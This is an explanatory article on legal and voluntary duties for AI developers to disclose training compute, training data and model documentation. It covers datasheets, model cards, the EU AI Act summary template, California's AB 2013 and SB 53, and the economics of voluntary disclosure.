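# Mandatory disclosure of AI training compute, training data and model documentation

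## What AI developers can be asked to disclose, and to whom

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, to customers or to a government body. Laws requiring food labels and company accounts are examples. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, South Korea and some US states have written similar mandates for artificial intelligence. Depending on the law, a company that trains an AI model may have to report how much computation the training took, what data the model was trained on, or how the finished model performed in tests. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

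### How a model is trained

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts as billions of numbers, called parameters, set at random. Its developer collects text from websites, books and computer code, filters out duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model takes in a run of tokens and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. After weeks or months of repeating this step an enormous number of times, the model can continue almost any text. In a shorter second phase, the developer uses written examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer then tests the model,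 usually adds filters and tools around it, and releases it.

Developers can be asked to report computation, data and the properties of the finished model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model that year, as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Engineers can argue over which operations to count, but the result is a single figure, which makes compute the simplest of the three to state and convenient for legislators.

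Training data is hard to summarize. A developer can report how much data it used, what kinds of sources the data came from, when it collected the data, how it filtered them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. Provenance is often the hardest part to report, because training sets contain other people's datasets, which may contain still others. It covers where the data came from, how and when the developer obtained them, and under what rights. A developer can also report the finished model's size, intended uses, test results and known failures, though the results and known failures depend on which tests someone chose to run.

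### Datasheets and model cards

Many of the forms that now appear in law resemble two documents that researchers proposed in 2018, when no government required either. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent, and they thought this was causing harm. They cited a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. A skewed dataset can cause errors in every system built on it.

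A datasheet answers around fifty questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some cover basic facts, such as how many items the dataset holds and whether they are a sample of something larger. Others cover who paid for the dataset, what the workers who labelled it earned and, if it concerns people, whether they knew about the collection, consented to it and can withdraw that consent. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers.

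Gebru and her co-authors designed datasheets mainly for people who use datasets and people who make them. Users would learn enough to choose a suitable dataset, while creators would have to think about what they were doing. To encourage this reflection, the paper asks creators to read every question before collecting any data and opposes automating the answers. It adds that policymakers and the people whose data a dataset contains might also find datasheets valuable.

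Timnit Gebru and her co-authors tested the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in their own section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about facts from which a reader could judge compliance. This is relevant to later disclosure laws because a team that won't state in writing that it complies may still describe how it asked for consent.

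By the 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets", Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets take time and can expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. They also wrote that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. A legislator who adopts the format therefore gets a good set of questions but still needs a separate way to check the answers.

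Model cards apply the same thinking to the trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each release. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central requirement is to report results separately by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of the people concerned.

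"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards that show how documentation can reveal a model's faults. The first covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The second compares two versions of a program that scores the "toxicity" of online comments. The early version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the later one had largely corrected the fault. A developer who had prepared the card before the first release might have caught the fault sooner.

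The model card is much less demanding about training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn in the template that this section may not be possible to provide in practice, and they accept minimal information where the data is proprietary. The toxicity card lists its training data as proprietary, adding only that it includes comments from forums such as those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommend third-party audits alongside it.

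Only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, had a model card, according to a survey cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The survey also found little agreement on what a card should contain.

The model card format also suited the models of 2018 better than their successors. A smile detector does one task, and its errors are easy to count. A chatbot can write software, give medical advice or help somebody plan a crime, so two pages of error rates by age and sex would leave out most of what matters about it. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised reports on model testing, notes that the model card template has room for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

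Some developers publish system cards with new models. These reports are longer than model cards and focus on safety testing. They cover the filters and usage rules around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which credits model cards among its inspirations, was about sixty pages long and described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, was over a hundred pages long. There is no common template, and each company decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The longer reports have done little to help readers compare models, which is what Mitchell and her co-authors most wanted.

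### Six choices in a disclosure duty

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits academic advocates of "nutrition facts" for AI with part of the impetus behind the data rules in Europe and California. To turn such a template into a statute, drafters must decide who reports, what they report, to whom, when, above what threshold, and with what penalty for failure.

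Disclosure rules usually apply to the developer. The EU's AI Act covers the provider of a general-purpose AI model, its term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. California's AB 2013, a law on training data, also covers companies that substantially modify a model somebody else made. Rules could also cover the developer's suppliers. Much training takes place on computers rented from cloud companies, and a know-your-customer rule would require those companies to verify who their customers are and report certain ones. Data vendors may know more about the origin of a dataset than the developer who bought it, though Shen and colleagues observe that existing rules concentrate on developers.

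Disclosure of training data can range from a paragraph of description to the data itself. Shen and her co-authors sort the options into levels. At the lowest level, a developer describes the dataset and how it was obtained. The next level is access. A modest version would let an outsider submit a document and learn whether the training set contains it, while stronger versions would open samples or the whole dataset to inspection. The EU and California summaries are at the level of description. Descriptions are the least burdensome to provide but reveal the least, and an outsider who can only query the finished model will struggle to check them.

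The audience affects how much a developer can reasonably disclose, and the EU Act sets different requirements for each audience. Model providers must publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must also keep technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must give separate documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build products on their models. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, similarly requires both published reports and confidential summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

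When developers should disclose information depends on its purpose. A customer choosing a model needs information at release. A government worried about a dangerous model wants it earlier. Under the EU Act, a company that knows it is developing a model of the most advanced class must tell the European Commission while the model is still in development, according to the Commission's page on its enforcement powers. After release, an accident may trigger disclosure. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

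Laws commonly exempt small developers by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heavier requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AB 2013 has no size threshold, which makes sense for its purpose because a small model can infringe copyright too.

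Penalties vary widely. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won (around $20,000), which would hardly deter a large developer. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so anyone enforcing it has to rely on California's general unfair competition law.

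These choices depend on one another. Drafters who want the information made public will have to accept less detail, because competitors will see it too. If they want more detail, they need a regulator able to understand it. A high compute threshold suits a law about catastrophic risk but would severely weaken one about copyright.

### One figure, three readers

The size of a training dataset is a seemingly neutral fact, but its usefulness depends on who reads it. Meta, for example, has disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens.

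Suppose a novelist wants to know whether Meta used her books. A million novels of 100,000 words each would come to roughly 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, so a dataset of that size could include every novel she has heard of or none of them. The total does suggest that Meta collected text on a scale nobody could achieve by licensing novels one at a time. But to enforce her rights, she needs a list of sources or, better, a way to check whether a particular book is in the dataset. That information needs to be public, or at least available to her, and it is still useful years after the model's release.

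For a company in Bangkok that wants to build a customer-service assistant in Thai, the total number of training tokens matters less than the breakdown. Meta reported that about 8% of the tokens were multilingual, which is more than a trillion tokens spread across many languages. Before it commits to the model, the company needs to know what share was Thai, what kind of Thai it was, and when collection stopped. Receiving this information under a confidentiality agreement would serve it as well as publication.

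A security agency can do more with the token count alone than either of them can. Multiplying the count by the model's 405 billion parameters and by six, a standard rule of thumb, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate of training compute tells the agency roughly which other models to compare this one with. The agency has little use for the titles of books in the training data. It wants a precise compute figure, preferably while training is still under way, and may well prefer that foreign developers never see it.

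The EU Act already requires developers to disclose the size of their training data in two ways. The public summary gives the size of the text data as a broad band, with the highest starting at 10 trillion tokens, while the technical documentation that the AI Office can request must include the number of data points. The novelist gets the band, which hardly helps her, although the summary also has a section on sources. Shen and colleagues call the general problem a "specification gap", a mismatch between the goal of a disclosure rule and the information that would serve it.

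### The laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and the EU amended it in 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter on penalties took effect that same month, but without its article on fines for model providers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission therefore could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers over model providers began, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

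The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the AI Omnibus. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Where a company builds a product on its own model, the law also now lets AI Office officials inspect premises, copy records and fine the company for misleading answers.

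The Omnibus did not postpone the disclosure duties of model providers. It rewrote paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added a paragraph 4, but left paragraph 3 unchanged. Paragraph 3, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline is easy to overlook because the Commission's timeline entry for 2 August 2027 mentions only regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new systems.

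The two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act followed three weeks later, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers, in December 2025. AI Law Tracker, a site that follows state legislation, lists it as enacted, with a date of 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is the only law in the table that no developer has to obey yet.

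| Law | Who it covers | From what date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10²⁵ FLOP) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before that date; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 | 1 January 2026 |
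| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it in South Korea, with safety duties for models from 10²⁶ FLOP | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

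## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

Meta published the training compute of Llama 3.1 although no law required it to, and OpenAI and Anthropic began writing system cards on their own initiative. People who want to leave disclosure to developers expect voluntary disclosure to continue. They argue that customers will demand the information they need, while a legal duty would add paperwork and reveal some of a company's most valuable knowledge to its rivals.

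The Trump administration leans toward leaving disclosure to developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told federal agencies to find and remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide to the plan, sums it up as "regulation must not stifle innovation". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

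Business groups have backed voluntary reporting. Business at OECD represents companies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed a common format that companies would use "at the discretion of individual organizations". Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce made the commercial case in a July 2026 guest post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She sees the bigger threat as countries writing rules that define risk and transparency differently.

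Others have fought particular mandates. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, as Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that doesn't sell AI models, opposed AB 412, a California bill that would make developers track and disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data. Mullin (2025), in *California’s A.B. 412*, called this "an impossible standard" that could crush startups and strengthen the largest companies' hold on AI.

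Few of these people reject every mandate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies have asked the federal government to lead on transparency so that they can follow one rule instead of several state ones. Even Dean Ball, the main author of the Action Plan, has proposed transparency measures as a common-sense part of AI regulation, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The case for purely voluntary disclosure therefore depends more on an economic argument than on its political backers.

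### How silence can give a seller away

Grossman's model in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) implies that a law requiring sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law forbidding them to lie, provided that sellers can make their claims cheaply and buyers can check them. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. They can also infer that a box without a label is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

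Grossman's seller is a monopolist, so the result does not require competition, but it is easier to follow with several sellers. For example, three AI developers might have models of quality 9, 6 and 3, where quality means anything customers will pay for, such as well-documented and properly licensed training data. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the three scores but not which model has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

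If all three developers stay silent, customers expect the average and pay 6 for each model. The best developer can raise its price to 9 by publishing its score. Customers then know that the two silent models are the 6 and the 3, so they will pay only 4.5 for either. The middle developer therefore publishes too and gets 6. Customers can now work out that the last developer's quality is 3, so it gets 3 whether or not it publishes. Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling.

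The result also covers vague statements. If a developer says its data comes from "a variety of sources", the buyers in Grossman's model assume the worst quality consistent with those words. If customers of AI companies behaved the same way, a statute listing required facts would be redundant, though the law against false statements would still be essential.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

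The unravelling continues only if disclosure costs little. Suppose it costs each of the three developers 2. The best one still publishes, because it gets 9 minus 2, or 7, which is more than the 6 it would get if everyone stayed silent. The middle one would get only 4 by publishing but 4.5 by staying silent, so the unravelling stops after one step. At a cost of 4, nobody publishes.

For AI developers, preparing the document accounts for little of this cost. A company that already tracks its computing bill can state its training compute at almost no cost. A list of the books in its training data might take longer to compile, but the greater expense comes from lawsuits by authors who find their books on it. The theory therefore predicts that developers will volunteer compute figures more readily than data sources.

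Customers also have to be able to check developers' claims. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which any buyer can count, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. A customer can check a model's score on a public test by running the test again, but the origin of its training data is harder to check. If customers can't tell a true account from a false one, the developer of quality 3 can describe itself as a 9, and developers gain nothing by disclosing honestly.

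Grossman's remedy for claims that are too hard to check is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Similarly, in 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers, and pay any damages, if copyright holders sued them over the output of its AI assistants. A customer with that promise has much less need to know what is in the training data, but the promise doesn't help writers whose books are in it.

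Finally, customers must notice when a developer stays silent and treat it as bad news, which requires them to believe that the developer has the information. Training sets often contain other people's datasets, so a developer may not know where all its data came from. Suppose customers think there is an even chance that a developer doesn't know the quality of its own model. Developers that know their model is a 9 or a 6 still publish. Among the silent ones, three-quarters don't know their model's quality, which averages 6, and a quarter know their model is a 3. Customers will pay 5.25 for a silent developer's model. The worst developer therefore gets 5.25 instead of 3 by staying silent, and it has a reason never to look closely at its own data.

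These conditions are easiest to meet when businesses buy from other businesses. A bank choosing a model has a procurement department that can send questions and reject a developer that doesn't answer. Someone using a free chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to notice that the developer has published nothing about its training data.

A more serious difficulty is that the economic model includes only buyers and sellers. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books is not a customer, and her interest doesn't lower the price anyone will pay. The same is true of a government worried about dangerous models. Customers may even prefer a model trained on pirated books if it writes better and the developer carries the legal risk. Unravelling could lead developers to disclose everything customers want to know and still leave the novelist and the government uninformed.

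Stanford HAI's ranking of thirteen companies offers some evidence on whether the market penalises companies that don't disclose. Its researchers concluded in December 2025 that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. They also found companies secretive about training compute, which should be the easiest figure to reveal. Unravelling has evidently not gone far, though the ranking can't establish which of the conditions for it failed.

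### Rivals, outdated forms and small developers

Opponents of mandates also argue that some information is worth more to rivals than to anyone else. A developer may train many small models on different mixtures of code, textbooks and web pages to find out which mixture works best. If it has to publish that mixture, competitors get the result without paying for the experiments, and developers have less reason to run them in future. Critics raise similar concerns about almost every bill on the subject. Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* lists exposure of trade secrets, a chilling effect on AI development and the administrative burden as likely objections to the TRAIN Act, a federal training-data bill.

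The security argument is that disclosure could help foreign states as well as competitors. A government trying to catch up would want to know how much compute a leading model took and how its developer filtered the data. Filing these details confidentially with a regulator keeps them from ordinary competitors, but it also puts several companies' secrets in one office, where a foreign intelligence service might steal them all at once.

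Both arguments are strongest against disclosing detailed training recipes and weakest against disclosing totals. Meta evidently judged that it could publish the number of tokens, the share of multilingual text and the compute for Llama 3.1 without much harm to itself. Naming data sources falls somewhere in between. Rivals can already collect most of the public web themselves, so a developer that keeps its sources secret may be more worried about lawsuits than about competition.

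A disclosure form written into statute can also go out of date. The model card, for instance, was a poor fit for chatbots within a few years of its introduction. When the voluntary Hiroshima form, described below, appeared in February 2025, it had no question about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The OECD added such a question in a new version in May 2026. Legislatures seldom move that fast, but they can put the duty in the statute and let officials write the form, as the EU did with its template for the public summary.

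One argument against mandatory disclosure is that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small developers. If compliance cost $200,000 a year, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup earning $2 million and a negligible share of Microsoft's. A duty like the one in AB 412 would burden small developers even more, because a ten-person company training on the open web would have to compare enormous quantities of text with a register of copyrighted works, much as a large company would.

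Few estimates of the burden exist. The instructions for the OECD's voluntary form, the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, put the time needed at three to four hours, depending on how readily the information is available. That is a poor guide to the burden of a mandate, because companies filling in the form can decide how much detail to give and are told to omit anything confidential. Tracing the origin of a dataset after the fact could take far longer than describing a company's policies. The new version of the form includes an optional question about staff time and annual compliance expenses, so better figures may follow.

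Lawmakers can answer much of the small-developer objection by exempting small developers. The compute threshold in California's SB 53 means that a ten-person company has nothing to file. Exemptions work less well for training data, because an author's claim is just as strong when the company that copied her work is small. A short form with broad categories would be a better way to reduce the burden on small firms there, though it would give authors less information than full disclosure.

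### The voluntary schemes

The three main alternatives to a mandate all focus on safety and risk management, and involve very little disclosure about data or compute.

| Scheme | Training data | Training compute | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Nothing | Nothing | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Nothing | Nothing | A published framework for managing severe risks |
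| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025, revised 2026) | How the company informs others about its data sources | No question in the transparency section | Which kinds of reports the company publishes, with links |

The Biden White House announced the first scheme in July 2023 with seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By the following summer, sixteen companies had signed. EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* lists eight promises, including security testing before release and research on watermarks. The promise closest to a model card is to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Under the wording in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, those reports also cover societal risks such as bias.

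The commitments have no reporting form and no penalty for breaking them. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies to account. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' promises alone, and they still stand.

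The Seoul commitments date from an international AI summit in May 2024, and their sixteen initial signatories included Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess whether a model posed severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model approached that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish such a framework. Elsewhere the promise remains voluntary, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* cites it as an example to follow in setting risk thresholds.

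The Hiroshima process is the most developed of the three. The G7 countries began it in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies describe how they follow the code through a reporting framework run by the OECD. The original version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked whether a company provided information about its sources of training data "as appropriate" and had no question about compute. The 2026 version asks how the company provides the information, with tick-box answers such as public documentation or reports to regulators. Another set of boxes covers model cards and controls against using pirate sites. A company can therefore answer both sets truthfully without naming any dataset, although the form requests links to anything the company has published.

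Participation is growing. Companies and other organisations filed 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, compared with 25 in all of 2025. The next analysis will cover reports filed by 15 January 2027. The OECD's public list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and a Korean preparatory school. Neither Meta nor xAI is named, though two American entries have no name. In May, the OECD (2026) listed the French developer Mistral among the organisations that had pledged a report, but Mistral had not appeared on the public list by 19 November.

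The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them. It has also struggled to make them comparable. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and only one focused mainly on models. Bogen and her co-authors think the loose format attracted a wide range of companies but makes the reports harder to compare. The tick-boxes in the new version are partly meant to fix this.

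Researchers at the University of Tokyo found the same trade-off when they interviewed eleven of the companies. Some used their reports to inform business clients, much as the economic argument would predict, and many found the internal work of preparing a report as valuable as publishing it. But when the researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, they feared that rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. They may be right about a young voluntary scheme, but their objection is a problem for the argument from unravelling, which works only if buyers can rank sellers and pay the worst ones less.

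The current US government has added its own voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The order states that this is not mandatory licensing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre review models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024. xAI made this agreement while it was suing California over a requirement to publish a description of its training data.

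## The case for publishing summaries of training data

Laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data exist mainly to help people who aren't the developers' customers, since market pressure does little for them. These people include novelists whose books a developer may have copied, people whose old forum posts ended up in a training set, and university researchers trying to explain a model's errors. Supporters argue that nobody can enforce a right, negotiate a licence or trace a bias to its source without knowing what data the developer used.

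### What outsiders need to know

An artist in California has to sue to find out whether a developer trained on a particular work, according to *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill AB 412. The staff thought a lawsuit "simply out of the question" for many artists because the largest developers are so wealthy.

To tell whether they have a legal claim, authors may need to know where a developer got their books, as well as whether it trained on them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, the court ruled that training on books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic had taken more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and it set up a $1.5 billion fund to settle the case.

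A publisher that can't show its work was used to train a model may have trouble getting a court to rule on the training. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the Budapest court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court of Justice to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Disclosure might have removed that obstacle, but not his other objection, that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

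Licensing depends on the same information, since a photographer would struggle to negotiate a price for pictures without knowing whether the developer already has them. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists and co-sponsored AB 412, argues that disclosure would also help developers, who could reassure artists whose work they hadn't used and offer deals to those whose work they had.

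Privacy advocates want to know whether developers train on personal data. European law lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and, in some circumstances, have it erased, but they first need a reason to think that the company has any. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, gives the example of a developer that also runs an email service or social network, whose users need to know whether it trains on their messages.

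Researchers need more than a list of sources. If a developer's filter for offensive language also removes a lot of harmless writing by gay people, the model may handle topics related to gay people badly even though the original data covered them well. Open Future therefore wants developers to describe their filtering as well as their sources. Adam Buick, a legal scholar, adds that outsiders may spot problems that a developer's own team would miss. *Copyright and AI training data* (Buick, 2025) also traces how developers became more secretive.

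OpenAI named the datasets used to train GPT-3 when it announced the model in 2020: a filtered version of Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), the web dataset WebText2, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. For GPT-4, in 2023, it mentioned only publicly available data and data licensed from others, citing competition and safety. Buick finds neither reason convincing. He argues that protecting a company from imitators only sometimes serves the public, and that guarding a model's parameters would probably do more to keep dangerous AI away from criminals than keeping its training data secret. He suspects that fear of copyright claims matters more. He also cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which reported that many companies avoided keeping records of their training data for fear they would be used as evidence against them. A duty to publish a summary would give those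 companies a reason to start keeping records.

Buick nevertheless considers transparency insufficient on its own, because it only helps people enforce rights they already have. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. A summary can help an owner who opted out find out whether the developer complied, but it doesn't help an illustrator who had never heard of opting out. In the United States, where dozens of lawsuits over training are still pending, the usefulness of a summary depends on how courts rule on fair use.

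### The EU template, field by field

The AI Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, specifies what the summary must include. The summary must cover all kinds of data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright applies, and is required for free and open-source models too. It need not cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

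The form begins with the provider's name, the model's name and release date, and any earlier model it builds on. The provider then ticks a size band for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle band covers a 10,000-fold range. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

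The second part covers sources. For public datasets, meaning free collections that anyone can download, the provider must name and link to each "large" one, defined as more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Smaller ones need only a general description. Even very big collections can fall below this threshold. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens, so a free collection of a million novels, at about 130 billion tokens, could go unnamed.

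Providers have to disclose less about private data. A provider that has licensed data from copyright owners or their representatives says so and ticks the types of data, without naming the owners. It must name other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if their use is already public knowledge; otherwise, it describes them in general terms.

The fields on web crawling are the most demanding. Providers must name their crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages, and explain what each is for. They must also say how the crawlers respond to paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files, in which site owners state what crawlers may copy. They must give the months when crawling began and ended, describe the kinds of site visited, and list the 10% of domain names, such as example.com, from which they took the most content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the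 top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

An illustrator's personal website is unlikely to be in the top 10% of scraped domains, which providers must list. For other sites, the European Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The list also excludes Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset because somebody else compiled it. A provider that relied entirely on Common Crawl would therefore have to name the archive but none of the sites in it.

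The next fields cover user data and synthetic data (data generated by another AI model). Providers must state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe those products. For synthetic data, they must name any model on the market that produced it and give some information about unreleased models, including their own. These disclosures are partly meant to stop a developer from training one model on undisclosed data and then using its output to train another. A final field covers everything else, such as books the company scanned itself or examples that paid workers wrote.

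In the last part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs, including those that applied to datasets it got from others, and what it did to remove illegal content such as child abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The Commission again accepts a general description.

Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model in the EU. If they train it further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. Providers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, if they explain why.

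### How the template protects trade secrets

The template does not require the exact mixture of training data, which is often a developer's most valuable secret. Size bands cover all sources together, so a rival can learn that a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text but not how many came from patents. The template requires the most detail about public datasets, because their contents are already public, and the least about licensed data, because the owners signed the contracts and already know about them.

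The trade-off has a legal basis in recital 107 of the Act's preamble, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". The Commission concluded from this that it could not demand a list of individual works.

Open Future thinks developers claim too much information as trade secrets. Under EU law, information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A dataset that anyone can download isn't secret, so it doesn't qualify. Even where the data is secret, a summary may have little value to a rival, who can't reconstruct the data from it. The law also allows governments to require disclosure of real trade secrets in the public interest.

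This argument works well for the names of public datasets. It is less convincing for a ranked list of domains, because a rival could learn which sites a successful developer found worth crawling, even though every page on them is public. The Commission's compromise reveals some of that information but not how much weight each source received.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Four concern where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and when the developer first used it. Five concern what it contains: the number of data points, their types, and whether the data includes personal information, aggregate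 consumer information (data about groups of consumers) or intellectual property (copyright, trademarks and patents). The other three are how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

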